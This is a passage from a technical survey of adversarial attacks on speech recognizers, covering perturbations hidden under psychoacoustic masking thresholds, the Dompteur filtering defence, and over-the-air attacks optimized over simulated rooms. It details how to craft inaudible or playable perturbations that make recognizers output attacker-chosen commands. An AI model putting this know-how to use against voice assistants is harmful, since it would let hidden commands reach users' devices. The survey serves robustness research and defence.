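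2. **Normalized power spectrum.** With $s_x(k)$ as bin k of a window's spectrum and N = 2,048, the level of the bin is $p_x(k) = 10\log_{10}|s_x(k)/N|^2$. A file does not contain the volume at which somebody will play it, so they set the loudest bin to 96 dB:

$$\bar p_x(k) = 96 - \max_k p_x(k) + p_x(k).$$

   The perturbation's spectrum gets the same shift, which puts the two on one scale.

3. **Choice of maskers.** A bin counts as a masker if it is a local peak, lies above the threshold in quiet (the faintest level audible when nothing else is playing) and is the strongest bin within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands, within which sounds interfere strongly with each other. A frequency f in hertz lies at

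$$b(f) = 13\arctan\frac{0.76f}{1000} + 3.5\arctan\Big(\frac{f}{7500}\Big)^2.$$

   The energy of the two neighbouring bins is added to each masker's own.

4. **Spreading.** A masker at Bark position $b_i$ with level $\bar p$ hides a sound at position $b_j$ up to the level

$$T = \bar p - 6.025 - 0.275\,b_i + SF,$$

   where SF falls off on two slopes. With $\Delta b = b_j - b_i$, it is $27\,\Delta b$ for sounds below the masker in frequency and $(-27 + 0.37\max\{\bar p - 40, 0\})\,\Delta b$ for sounds above it.

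5. **Sum.** The threshold $\theta_x$ in each bin combines the contributions of all maskers with the threshold in quiet. Qin and colleagues describe masking as additive in the logarithmic domain, but their formula converts each level to power, adds the powers and converts back.

Take a masker at 1,000 Hz with a level of 80 dB, and ask how loud a perturbation may be at 1,250 Hz. The two frequencies lie at 8.51 and 9.97 Bark, 1.46 Bark apart. The slope above an 80 dB masker is −27 + 0.37 × 40 = −12.2 dB per Bark, which costs 17.9 dB over that distance. The fixed offset is −6.025 − 0.275 × 8.51 = −8.4 dB. The masker therefore hides sounds at 1,250 Hz up to

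$$T = 80 - 8.4 - 17.9 = 53.8\ \text{dB}.$$

The threshold in quiet at 1,250 Hz is 2.5 dB, so adding it to the masker's 53.8 dB does not change the total at this precision. This one masker has raised the permitted level by 51 dB. If a second masker also contributed 53.8 dB, the total would be 56.8 dB.

Masking is much weaker at frequencies below the masker than above it. At 750 Hz, which is 1.74 Bark below the masker, the slope is 27 dB per Bark and the threshold is only 24.6 dB. A perturbation built to this model therefore tends to lie at frequencies just above the strong parts of the speech.

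### Why clipping is not an exact projection

A perturbation δ is allowed if it stays below $\theta_x$ in every bin of every window. *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) calls the set of allowed perturbations the perceptual ball and scales its size with a budget Δ in decibels, where 0 dB is the threshold itself and a negative value keeps δ further below it. The ball is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so every perturbation has exactly one nearest point in the set.

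Finding that point is hard because the bins are not independent. Each sample falls in four overlapping windows, so the transform turns 16,000 samples a second into about 64,000 numbers. If an attacker clips those numbers one by one, the result usually matches no waveform, as also happens with limits on spectrogram cells. The inverse transform then returns the closest waveform, which may break the limits again.

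Suppose the perturbation contains a steady tone that the speech masks in every window except one. Clipping deletes the tone from that window, but the overlapping windows still contain it. With Qin and colleagues' window settings, the usual least-squares inverse therefore restores the tone in that window to 58% of its original amplitude, a reduction of less than 5 dB, however low the threshold there is. Alternating between clipping and inverting converges on an allowed perturbation, though not generally the nearest one, and each repetition adds computation.

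Some researchers accept the approximation. Shamsaie and Modarressi clip each bin and invert. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked networks that remove noise from speech. They also clipped each bin to its threshold, keeping its phase, and found that this worked better than a variant of the penalty that Qin and colleagues use. So PGD is possible under a masking limit, but without the exact one-line projection that an amplitude cap allows.

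### The hinge penalty and the two-stage attack

The penalty that Qin and colleagues use in place of a projection charges for every decibel above the threshold:

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{\lfloor N/2\rfloor + 1}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor N/2\rfloor}\max\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\,0\}.$$

This is a hinge penalty, which is flat up to a point and then rises. In the example, a perturbation at 60 dB in the 1,250 Hz bin adds 6.2 to the sum, while one at 50 dB adds nothing, so making it quieter would not lower the penalty. The full loss is $\ell_{net} + \alpha\,\ell_\theta$, where $\ell_{net}$ is the cross-entropy for the attacker's chosen sentence and α sets the weight given to staying hidden.

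Minimizing both terms from the start worked badly, because a large perturbation that fools the network is hard to push under the threshold afterwards. They therefore split the search into two stages:

- For the first 1,000 steps, α is zero and an L-infinity cap limits δ. The cap starts at 2,000 on the 16-bit scale. Every ten steps, if the recognizer outputs the chosen sentence, the attack lowers the cap to 80% of its value, or of the perturbation's largest sample if that is smaller.
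- For the next 4,000 steps there is no cap, and α starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps the attack multiplies α by 1.2 if the example works, and every 50 steps it multiplies α by 0.8 if the example fails.

The attack makes each perturbation as hard to hear as it can while still producing the target sentence, and the amount by which δ still exceeds the threshold varies from clip to clip. This is a drawback for a developer who wants a fixed training budget, because two people who run the attack with different settings will search different sets of perturbations.

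The implemented penalty also differs from the one in the formula. Logarithms made the gradients unstable, so Qin and colleagues removed them and compared powers instead of decibels. A 20 dB excess over the threshold then adds about 130,000 times more to the penalty in a bin with a threshold of 53.8 dB than in one with a threshold of 2.5 dB. The penalty therefore does much less to discourage faint violations in the quiet parts of the spectrum, although a listener could hear those too.

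Ettenhofer and colleagues dropped the first stage and used a single loss with both terms from the start. Their masked attack produced the target sentence at some point in the search in 95.5% of cases, compared with 94.5% without masking, so the two stages are not always necessary. Variants of the penalty are still in use. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) replaces the average excess with its L2 norm. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which uses perturbations against speech synthesis, averages the excess across frequencies and also limits the L2 norm of δ.

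### Scaling the gradient, or weighting the energy

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to scale the gradient. The attack targets Kaldi, an open-source recognizer in which a neural network estimates the speech sounds in each frame and a separate statistical model finds the most likely words. At each step, the attack computes the room left in every bin, $\Phi = H - D$, where H is the hearing threshold and D is the level of the perturbation. It adds a tolerance λ, sets negative values to zero, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by it, so a bin with no room left stops changing. It also scales the gradient by the thresholds themselves, because the first factor alone did not always keep the perturbation within tight limits.

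They also use a different reference level, setting the loudest point of the whole utterance to 95 dB. Qin and colleagues' formula instead sets the loudest bin in each window to 96 dB, even in a nearly silent pause, so the two methods can give different thresholds for the same pause.

The tolerance λ has a large effect on attack success. After 500 steps on speech clips, the WER against the attacker's target sentence was 2% without hearing thresholds, 36% with λ = 20 dB and 138% with λ = 0. More steps helped, and with up to 5,000, at most 9 of 100 attempts failed in any condition, including λ = 0. A perturbation 20 dB above the threshold has 100 times the maximum energy that the model predicts will be inaudible, so a claim that an attack "uses masking" is hard to interpret unless λ is reported. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) also uses tolerances,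 between 0 and 40 dB, and a separate L2 limit.

In Schönherr and colleagues' listening tests, 22 people transcribed original and altered clips equally well, with word error rates of 12.59% and 12.61%. In a second test, listeners rated examples made with hearing thresholds significantly higher than examples made without them, but usually lower than the original. They had no clear preference among values of the tolerance λ, and only the ratings for 0 and 40 dB differed significantly. The smallest tolerance may not have been clearly preferred because it needed more steps, and each step can add noise.

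Szurley and Kolter replaced the hinge with a weighted sum of energy:

$$L_{percep}(\delta) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_n\sum_f w_n(f)\,|\delta_n(f)|^2, \qquad w_n(f) = 10^{-\beta t_n(f)}.$$

Here n indexes the N frames, $t_n(f)$ is the masking threshold in decibels and β is 0.06. The penalty on energy is smaller where the threshold is higher. With the thresholds from the example, the penalty per unit of energy at 1,250 Hz is about 1,200 times smaller beside the masker than in quiet. The penalty never drops to zero, so minimizing it favors reducing even inaudible parts of δ.

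A weighted sum of squares in frequency simplifies the computation because it equals $\delta_n^T G_n \delta_n$ in the time domain, where the matrix $G_n$ depends only on the clean recording. The attacker computes $G_n$ once and never transforms δ, which avoids the unstable logarithms. The hard limit is an ordinary L2 ball, which has an exact projection, and the masking model only influences where in the ball the search ends.

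Szurley and Kolter tested their attack on 100 clips with "open the door" as the target, and it succeeded every time with and without the weighting. The weighting lowered the average SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB but raised the PESQ score from 3.3 to 4.0. PESQ is an automatic estimate of speech quality on a scale from 0.5 to 4.5. A stronger weighting brought PESQ close to its maximum, and an even stronger one made the attack fail. Szurley and Kolter did not run a listening test. Because PESQ is itself a model of a listener, their result shows that two models of hearing are consistent, which is weaker evidence than the ratings that Schönherr and colleagues collected.

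### Dompteur: removing what people cannot hear

Schönherr and colleagues also guessed that training a recognizer on MP3-encoded audio as a defence would only move its weakness into the audible range. In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) pursue that result with a defence of the same name, which tries to make successful attacks audible. They argue that nobody can limit how much an attacker changes a recording, since the attacker can always replace it with a spoken command.

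It puts two filters in front of Kaldi. The psychoacoustic filter compares each value S(n,k) of the short-time spectrum with the hearing threshold H(n,k) and deletes everything at or below it:

$$T(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi,\\ S(n,k) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In Dompteur, Φ is a margin in decibels that the developer chooses. At Φ = 0, the filter removes only sounds that the psychoacoustic model classifies as inaudible. Larger values also remove quiet sounds that people can hear. A band-pass filter discards frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. Eisenhofer and colleagues then train the recognizer from scratch on about 81 hours of filtered speech from people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, so that it learns to do without the deleted content.

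On 42 minutes of clean test speech, unmodified Kaldi had a WER of 5.90%. The band-pass filter alone gave 5.55%, and both filters together gave 6.10% at Φ = 0 and 7.83% at Φ = 14. These are the best of three training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. When Eisenhofer and colleagues gave unmodified Kaldi the filtered speech, its WER rose from 5.90% to 8.74%, whereas Dompteur's rose only from 6.10% to 6.33% on unfiltered speech. This is good evidence that an ordinary recognizer relies on sounds people do not hear and can be trained not to.

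The attack that Schönherr and colleagues designed to hide under the thresholds failed completely, because the filter deletes that part of the signal. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore built an adaptive attack, which uses knowledge of the defence to compute gradients through both filters. The goal was to have 50 clips of about five seconds transcribed as "send secret financial report". They ran 2,000 steps at each of four step sizes and kept the successful result with the least noise for each clip.

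| System under attack | Successes out of 50 | Mean segmental SNR of successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 3 | 50 | 0.9 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 13 | 2 | −13.7 dB |
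| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | none |

At Φ = 0, which removes only inaudible content, every attack still worked, and the perturbations were only 2.4 dB louder than those of an attack on Kaldi that did not account for human hearing. Most of the protection comes from the higher settings, which delete speech that people can hear and reduce accuracy. Eisenhofer and colleagues recommend Φ of at least 12, which raises clean WER by at least 1.82 points.

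The Dompteur paper's main result is that its defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise. This is the difference between a signal-to-noise ratio of 8.7 dB for the masked attack on Kaldi, based on 37 successful attacks, and −15.6 dB at Φ = 12, based on two. The paper also takes the negative values to mean that the perturbation has more energy than the speech. This does not follow, because the ratio is averaged over 16-millisecond stretches, and noise in the pauses can make the average negative even when the speech is louder overall. The trend across settings is convincing, but the size of the effect at Φ = 12 is uncertain.

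The band-pass filter was much less effective against attacks. With the psychoacoustic filter switched off, narrower bands left the segmental SNR of successful attacks between 7.3 and 8.5 dB, because the attacker used the frequencies that remained. Even with the narrowest band, 500 to 3,000 Hz, 12 of 20 attacks succeeded, and clean WER rose to 7.09%.

Attackers can also start from sounds other than speech. At Φ = 12, attacks succeeded on 5 of 50 clips of birdsong and 3 of 50 clips of music. The successful music examples had a segmental SNR of 1.9 dB, compared with 23.3 dB for an unmasked attack on Kaldi. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the higher SNRs for music to its wider range of loudness, and say the music examples sound about as distorted as the others.

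Eisenhofer and colleagues recruited 355 people online to rate the quality of six types of clip: clean clips, attacks on Kaldi, attacks on three versions of Dompteur, and a deliberately degraded version. The type of clip explained 82% of the variation in ratings for speech, 76% for music and 69% for birdsong. Part of this effect was inevitable, because the six types included a clean clip and one built to be the worst, and the researchers excluded anyone who could not tell those two apart. But they chose the attack clips with the least noise at Φ = 12, which made the test harder for their defence.

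Dompteur's filter does guarantee something narrow. Content below the threshold plus Φ never reaches the network, whatever the attacker does. It does not follow that no quiet attack exists, for several reasons:

- The zero at Φ = 14 covers 50 clips and one target sentence, and Eisenhofer and colleagues say that other combinations might work.
- Their attacker treats the deleted bins as fixed at each step and gives them a gradient of zero, so it cannot see that making a bin slightly louder would let it through. The search may fail for that reason and not because the recognizer is robust. The results point this way, since at Φ = 9 the smallest step size produced 4 successes and the largest produced 23. An attack with a smooth approximation of the filter would be a better test.
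- They tested only targeted attacks, so the results do not cover an attacker who just wants to make speech unreadable to a machine.
- Audible noise protects people only if someone is listening and finds it suspicious. A program that transcribes uploaded files has no listener.

The experiments date from 2021 and used a hybrid recognizer. Eisenhofer and colleagues say the filters would work with any recognizer, but they did not test one that maps audio directly to text, as Whisper does.

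Shamsaie and Modarressi's 2026 preprint uses the masking threshold in training without deleting anything. They add random noise shaped like the threshold, along with noise inside the model, and train the model to respond as it would to clean audio. They tested a spoken dialogue model, not a transcriber. Against attackers limited to the threshold, their method reduced the share of attempts that forced a chosen response from 91.7% to 8.3%, while adversarial training with PGD reduced it to 19.4%. Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker, covering only perturbations about 26 dB below the threshold.

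### Whose ears, at what volume

The threshold describes an average listener, and some people hear better, especially the young at high frequencies. Listeners in Qin and colleagues' study could still tell some masked examples from the originals when they compared them directly. Researchers usually respond by leaving a margin. Schwarzer and colleagues lowered every threshold by 12 dB because people had detected earlier masked attacks. In their own comparison test, the perturbations were generally imperceptible, though results varied somewhat between participants and clips.

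Another weakness is that the model treats each frequency bin separately, while the ear pools energy over roughly one Bark. Near 1,250 Hz, one Bark is about 187 Hz wide, or 24 of Qin and colleagues' bins. A perturbation that fills all 24 to the limit has nearly 14 dB more energy than one that fills a single bin. This may partly explain why listeners hear perturbations that the model classifies as hidden, and why a margin of around 12 dB helps.

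Playback level causes a more serious problem. Setting the loudest component to 96 dB assumes very loud playback, whereas ordinary conversation is around 60 dB. Suppose the perturbation at 1,250 Hz sits at its masking threshold of 53.8 dB and the listener turns the volume down by 30 dB. The masker falls to 50 dB and the perturbation to 23.8 dB. But the masking threshold slopes down more steeply at frequencies above a quieter masker, at −23.3 dB per Bark, so the threshold at 1,250 Hz falls to 8.7 dB, including the threshold in quiet. By the model's formulas, the perturbation is now 15 dB above the level at which it becomes audible.

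Turning the volume up raises sounds that were hidden by the threshold in quiet above it. Schwarzer and colleagues convert samples explicitly to SPL instead of setting the loudest bin to 96 dB, which makes the assumed volume explicit, but they still have to assume one. With their 12 dB margin, the perturbation in the example would still be about 3 dB too loud after the volume change.

Qin and colleagues model only part of masking. They ignore temporal masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards and, more weakly, just before it. They also treat every masker as a pure tone, although noise-like maskers hide more. Both choices lower the threshold, which is cautious for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Ettenhofer and colleagues distinguish tones from noise, and Schwarzer and colleagues add temporal masking by taking whichever threshold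 is higher.

Lowering thresholds by 12 dB makes sense in an attack, but a developer setting a training budget should raise them by that margin instead. If the thresholds are too low, training leaves out some inaudible perturbations, and the recognizer does not learn to resist them. Raising the thresholds means training on some perturbations that people can hear, but this is less harmful than leaving out ones they cannot.

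## Limits for audio played through the air in a room

A phone assistant or smart speaker gets its audio from a microphone, so an attacker who cannot send it a file has to play the altered recording through a loudspeaker. The loudspeaker, the room and the microphone each change the sound, which can make even a large perturbation harmless. A physical threat model therefore counts only perturbations that still cause errors after playback, called over-the-air attacks. A developer who adopts this model can ignore many of the perturbations that PGD finds on files.

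This argument applies only when all audio reaches the recognizer through a microphone. A captioning or moderation service reads uploaded files, so an attacker's δ reaches it unchanged.

### What a room does to a perturbation

A room impulse response (RIR) is what a microphone would record after a single click at the loudspeaker. It contains the click and then a long series of weaker, later copies that have bounced off the walls. A digital recording is in effect a rapid series of clicks, one per sample, so the microphone receives the sum of one scaled and delayed copy of the RIR for every sample played. This operation is convolution. If r is the RIR, then

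$$(x * r)(n) = \sum_m x(m)\, r(n-m).$$

Convolution is linear, so $(x+\delta)*r = x*r + \delta*r$, and the recognizer receives echoing speech plus an echoing perturbation. In a room whose echoes take 0.4 seconds to die away, every sample of δ spreads over more than 6,000 later samples, so an attack that relies on exact sample values in the file loses them. If a person is speaking live and the loudspeaker plays only δ, the two sounds take different paths to the microphone, which receives $x*r_1 + \delta*r_2$.

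The derivative of received sample n with respect to played sample m is r(n − m), where r is the room's impulse response, so an attacker can compute gradients through a room as easily as through any layer of a network. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) adds convolution with r as an extra layer in front of the Kaldi recognizer while computing adversarial examples, then removes it.

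Most studies simulate room impulse responses (RIRs) with the image source method, which dates from 1979 and treats every wall as a mirror. A sound that bounces off the floor arrives as if it came from a second loudspeaker, as far below the floor as the real one is above it. The simulator places an imaginary loudspeaker for each of many possible paths with one or more reflections. For each one it adds a click to the RIR, delayed by the distance divided by the speed of sound and weakened by the distance and by what the walls absorb.

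Schönherr and colleagues played their examples in a lab measuring about 8 by 7 metres with a 2.8-metre ceiling. The loudspeaker and microphone were 1.2 metres above the floor and 2.97 metres apart. At 16,000 samples a second, the direct sound arrives after 138 samples. The floor echo travels 3.82 metres and arrives 40 samples later. If the floor reflects 90% of the amplitude, the echo has 70% of the direct sound's amplitude.

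Two copies of a sound this close together cancel at some frequencies and reinforce each other at others. Here the floor echo lowers the level at 1,000 Hz by about 10 dB and raises it at 1,250 Hz by about 4 dB. In the earlier example, an 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz hid a perturbation at 1,250 Hz of up to 53.8 dB. With the floor echo, the masker drops to about 70 dB and hides sounds at 1,250 Hz only up to about 39 dB, while a perturbation at the original 53.8 dB limit rises to about 58 dB. This one echo therefore puts a previously hidden perturbation about 19 dB above its masking threshold, though other echoes will change these figures.

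Qin and colleagues compute the masking threshold from the clean recording without accounting for the room, arguing that a room scales the perturbation and the threshold by the same factor. This is only roughly true, because the threshold at one frequency depends on maskers at other frequencies, which the room may scale differently.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker rarely knows the exact RIR, since it changes when anyone moves the phone. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by optimizing the perturbation for its average effect over many possible rooms. The method comes from work on images, in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For an untargeted attack, the average over t in the attacker's general problem becomes an average over random rooms:

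$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\big], \qquad t(x) = x * r,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is a probability distribution over rooms. Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Qin and colleagues draw a random room at each step and use its gradient as an estimate.

The budget includes the distribution $\mathcal{T}$ as well as the size limit on δ. Schönherr and colleagues describe a room with ten numbers: its length, width and height, three coordinates each for the loudspeaker and the microphone, and the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. In their generic distribution, the sides range from 2 to 15 metres, the height from 2 to 5 metres and the reverberation time from 0 to 1 second. An attack that fails under this distribution might succeed under one that covers only small bedrooms.

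The two parts of the budget work in opposite directions. Allowing more perturbations can only help the attacker, but allowing more rooms usually makes the attack weaker, since a single δ has to work in all of them. A developer who widens $\mathcal{T}$ to be thorough may therefore end up training against a feebler opponent. The order of the maximum and the average shows why:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

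In one threat model, the attacker chooses a single perturbation δ before learning which room it will be played in. In the other, the attacker knows the room and tailors δ to it. The second is the safer choice for training, because an attacker may well have visited the room. It usually also makes δ easier to search for, because the gradients all come from one room.

### A test in simulated rooms

Qin and colleagues optimized their perturbations over 1,000 randomly generated rooms, then tested them on Lingvo with 100 clips of read English and another 100 rooms from the same distribution.

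| Audio played in the 100 test rooms | Sentences exactly right | WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean speech, against the true transcript | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Attacks computed without rooms, against the attacker's sentence | 0% | not reported |
| Attacks optimized for rooms, smaller size limit | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Attacks optimized for rooms, larger size limit | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Attacks optimized for rooms and for masking | 49.65% | 22.98% |

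Lingvo transcribed the attacker's sentences more accurately than ordinary speech in the same rooms. The perturbations, unlike the speakers' voices, were optimized for echoes. Without echoes, Lingvo's WER on a larger set of 1,000 clean clips was 4.47%, so the echoes alone more than tripled its error rate.

The 49.65% rate for masking is probably somewhat too high. Qin and colleagues could make only 81% of the room-optimized examples quieter in this way. The other 19% never again worked in 8 out of 10 randomly drawn rooms during the search. The reported rate appears to cover only the 81%, in which case the rate over all the examples is nearer 40%.

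The test rooms came from the same simulator as the training rooms, so the experiment shows that a perturbation can generalize to new rooms from that simulator, but it is weak evidence about real rooms. Qin and colleagues say that their examples do not fully work over the air.

### What the simulation leaves out

An image source simulation typically models the room as an empty box with a point-like loudspeaker and a perfect microphone. Real loudspeakers and microphones strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and a small loudspeaker reproduces little bass. Loudspeakers also distort signals that are too strong, and convolution cannot describe this distortion. Real rooms have furniture, background noise and people who move, so the RIR can change in the middle of a sentence. A recognizer also cuts the sound into windows, and the attacker cannot know where the first window will start.

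Researchers add some of these effects to $\mathcal{T}$ as random transformations. Ettenhofer and colleagues add Gaussian noise and random shifts in time. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) hides its attacks in music and adds reverberation, white noise and random clips of other people talking. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a study of systems that verify a speaker's identity, uses a simulator trained to reproduce the effects of playback on sound. Its recordings come from a soundproof studio with the microphone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker, so most of the change in the sound comes from the equipment and very little from the room.

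How much each effect matters is harder to establish. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* removed the effects one at a time and played each resulting example ten times from a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. The recognizer produced the attacker's exact sentence in 4 of 10 plays with simulated rooms, time shifts and a frequency filter, in 2 without the filter, in 1 without the time shifts and in none without the rooms. The WER against the target was 9% with everything included and 87% without the rooms, so the rooms clearly mattered. The filter's contribution is doubtful, because a difference of two plays in ten could easily be chance and the filter passes everything from 50 to 8,000 Hz, while audio at 16,000 samples a second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz.

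The same paper reports that, unexpectedly, a stronger penalty for audible noise made the attack more reliable. But the search raised the penalty only after an example worked in all of the more than 700 simulated rooms, so the examples with the higher penalty had also been optimized for 11.5 hours instead of 1. The extra optimization may explain the improvement better than the stronger penalty does.

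### Playback in real rooms, 2020 to 2023

Schönherr and colleagues played 20 examples five times each in a lab with adjustable acoustics, after discarding any that were too loud to play without clipping. With a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, the WER against the attacker's sentence was 42.2%, and 5 of the 20 examples produced the exact sentence. At 0.65 seconds, the WER was 91.6% and no example did.

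These examples used simulated RIRs of 512 samples, which cover only 32 milliseconds. In a room with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, sound fades by less than 5 dB in that time, so the simulation cut off most of the echo. RIRs of 8,192 samples, about half a second, lowered the WER in the more reverberant setting from 91.6% to 68.7%. They also required a louder perturbation, which reduced the average segmental SNR from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. Keeping the perturbation near the hearing threshold made the attack much less reliable. The WER was then between 63% and 70% at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, and only the longest RIRs produced any exact successes (2 of 20).

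The examples also worked, with varying success, in rooms that the attack had not been designed for. The WER was 40.0% in a lecture room, 55.3% in a meeting room and 74.0% in an office. The office had the shortest reverberation time of the three, but its loudspeaker was the farthest away, at 3.7 metres. Putting the loudspeaker under a table or outside the door raised the WER by 7 to 31 points, though one of the 20 examples still worked from outside the office.

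Schönherr and colleagues also conclude that attackers are better off without information about the room, since examples made with generic simulated rooms did better than examples adapted to the lab. For speech, the WER was 42.2% with the generic rooms and 65.0% with the adapted ones. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks:

- The adapted examples also used simulated rooms, drawn from a narrower range. The RIR measured in the lab served only to decide when the search could stop, so the experiment did not compare simulated rooms with measured ones.
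- The narrower range assumed a ceiling between 3 and 5 metres high, but the lab's ceiling is at about 2.8 metres. The adapted distribution therefore left out the room it was meant to describe.
- Over speech, music and birdsong together, each method produced the exact sentence with 6 of 60 examples.

Ettenhofer and colleagues got the opposite result in a small office. They attacked a recognizer from the SpeechBrain toolkit with 50 clips and four target sentences, and played every example ten times. In simulated rooms, their room-optimized attack had a WER of 36.5% against the target. In the office it was 94.8% with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, 97.6% at 2 metres and 99.0% at 3 metres, and the recognizer never produced the exact target sentence. They suspect the main thing the simulation left out was the response of the loudspeaker and the microphone.

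A mismatch between the simulated rooms and the real one was also part of the problem. When they narrowed the range of simulated reverberation times from 0.2–0.8 seconds to 0.4–0.5 seconds for the sentence "Please open the door", the WER at half a metre fell from 95.0% to 74.8%, and 8.4% of plays gave the exact sentence. Almost half of those successes came from two clips that worked every time. Knowing the room therefore helped this attacker, which is consistent with the inequality above.

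They also compared ways of supplying the RIRs. In simulated rooms, a fixed pool of 32 RIRs gave a WER above 80%, a pool of 128 gave about 48%, and generating new RIRs at every step gave 10.7%. Whether the 128 came from one room or many made little difference, which suggests that the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone vary the sound more than the room's dimensions do. Training with a small fixed set of RIRs risks producing a recognizer that resists attacks only for those RIRs, but generating new ones adds some computation.

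### Playback tests on current recognizers

The studies from 2020 and 2023 attacked recognizers that Whisper and its successors have since overtaken. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) attacked Whisper and Meta's Omnilingual ASR, much more reliably than those studies attacked theirs. A loudspeaker plays a sound about a second long, resembling a phone notification or a car horn, at the start of speech or in a pause, rather than adding a quiet δ to the speech. The sound either inserts a chosen phrase at the start of the transcript or replaces the transcript altogether. One sound works for any speaker and any sentence because the objective averages over many utterances. The objective also averages over 271 measured RIRs, random filters, noise and silences of random length.

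On average, the inserted phrase appeared in 91.5% of recordings and the replacement transcript in 89.5%. The tests took place in an office, a studio apartment and a car. Noise reduced the success rate only slightly, and it stayed between 73% and 83% in a car moving at 40 to 50 miles an hour. In the office and the apartment, the loudspeaker stood only 10 or 20 centimetres from the laptop. Direct sound loses 20 dB between 20 centimetres and 2 metres, so these indoor figures do not apply to a loudspeaker across the room. The car tests are better evidence on distance, since the loudspeaker was near the driver's seat and the laptop was on the passenger seat, but a car interior is smaller than a room and has shorter echoes.

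*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested its feature-based attack over the air without optimizing it for rooms. After a loudspeaker played 100 utterances and smartphones re-recorded them, the WER against the true words was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean recordings played the same way. On files, the attack had given about 75% against Whisper's small model, so playback does not seem to have weakened it. The changes may survive because they take the form of speech, which loudspeakers and rooms carry well. Another possible reason is that the attack needed only a wrong transcript, not a particular one. Nobody has played an ordinary untargeted δ through the same equipment to separate these explanations. The paper calls the experiment preliminary and does not say how far the phones were from the loudspeaker.

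| Study | Recognizer | Loudspeaker to microphone | Goal | Result after playback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schönherr and colleagues | Kaldi | 3 m | Chosen sentence | 5 of 20 examples worked at the lowest reverberation |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues | SpeechBrain | 0.5 to 3 m | Chosen sentence | None worked before they narrowed the rooms |
| *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* | wav2vec 2.0 | Not stated | Chosen sentence | 4 of 10 plays |
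| Liu and colleagues | Whisper, Omnilingual ASR | 10 or 20 cm indoors | Inserted phrase or chosen transcript | About 90% of plays |
| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | Not named for this test | Not stated | Any wrong transcript | WER of 78.2%, against 7.5% for clean audio |

Untargeted playback tests need a clean comparison like the one in the last row. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) proposes perturbations that protect privacy by preventing recognizers from transcribing speech, and tests them by playing audio to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri. The protection generally weakened with distance. At 20 centimetres, though, background noise made the assistants miss more words, and the study counted those errors as successful protection. Without a clean recording played at the same distance, readers can't tell how many of the errors came from the noise and how many from the perturbation.

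### Digital and physical robustness are separate claims

Playing adversarial examples through the air is a poor test of a defence if they were optimized only as digital files. In Qin and colleagues' simulated rooms, every example computed without simulating a room failed against Lingvo, which had no defence. If such examples also fail against a trained recognizer, that is almost no evidence that the training worked. To test the training, the examples have to be optimized for playback and against the trained recognizer.

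Examples that work in many rooms need a larger perturbation budget. Adding rooms to the objective lowered the average SNR of Ettenhofer and colleagues' attack from 22.7 to 15.6 dB, which is about five times as much perturbation energy. Qin and colleagues first found the smallest cap at which an example worked in a single simulated room, then raised it by 300 or 400 units on the 16-bit scale to make the example work in many. That increase alone is at least four times the 73-unit cap that a 27 dB limit allows for the ten-second example clip. Listeners also notice these perturbations far more often, which weakens the attack when someone is in the room to hear it.

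A claim of robustness to physical attacks therefore needs a looser size limit than a claim about digital ones, and neither claim implies the other. A recognizer that withstands 27 dB perturbations in files has not been shown to withstand the louder 15 dB perturbations that survive a room. If a developer kept the 27 dB limit and trained only on perturbations that survive playback, there might be so few that the training would amount to little more than training on speech with echoes. This is still useful, given how much echoes raised Lingvo's errors on clean recordings, but it doesn't require adversarial perturbations. Adversarial training in rooms should therefore be compared with training on clean speech in simulated rooms to judge whether it adds anything.

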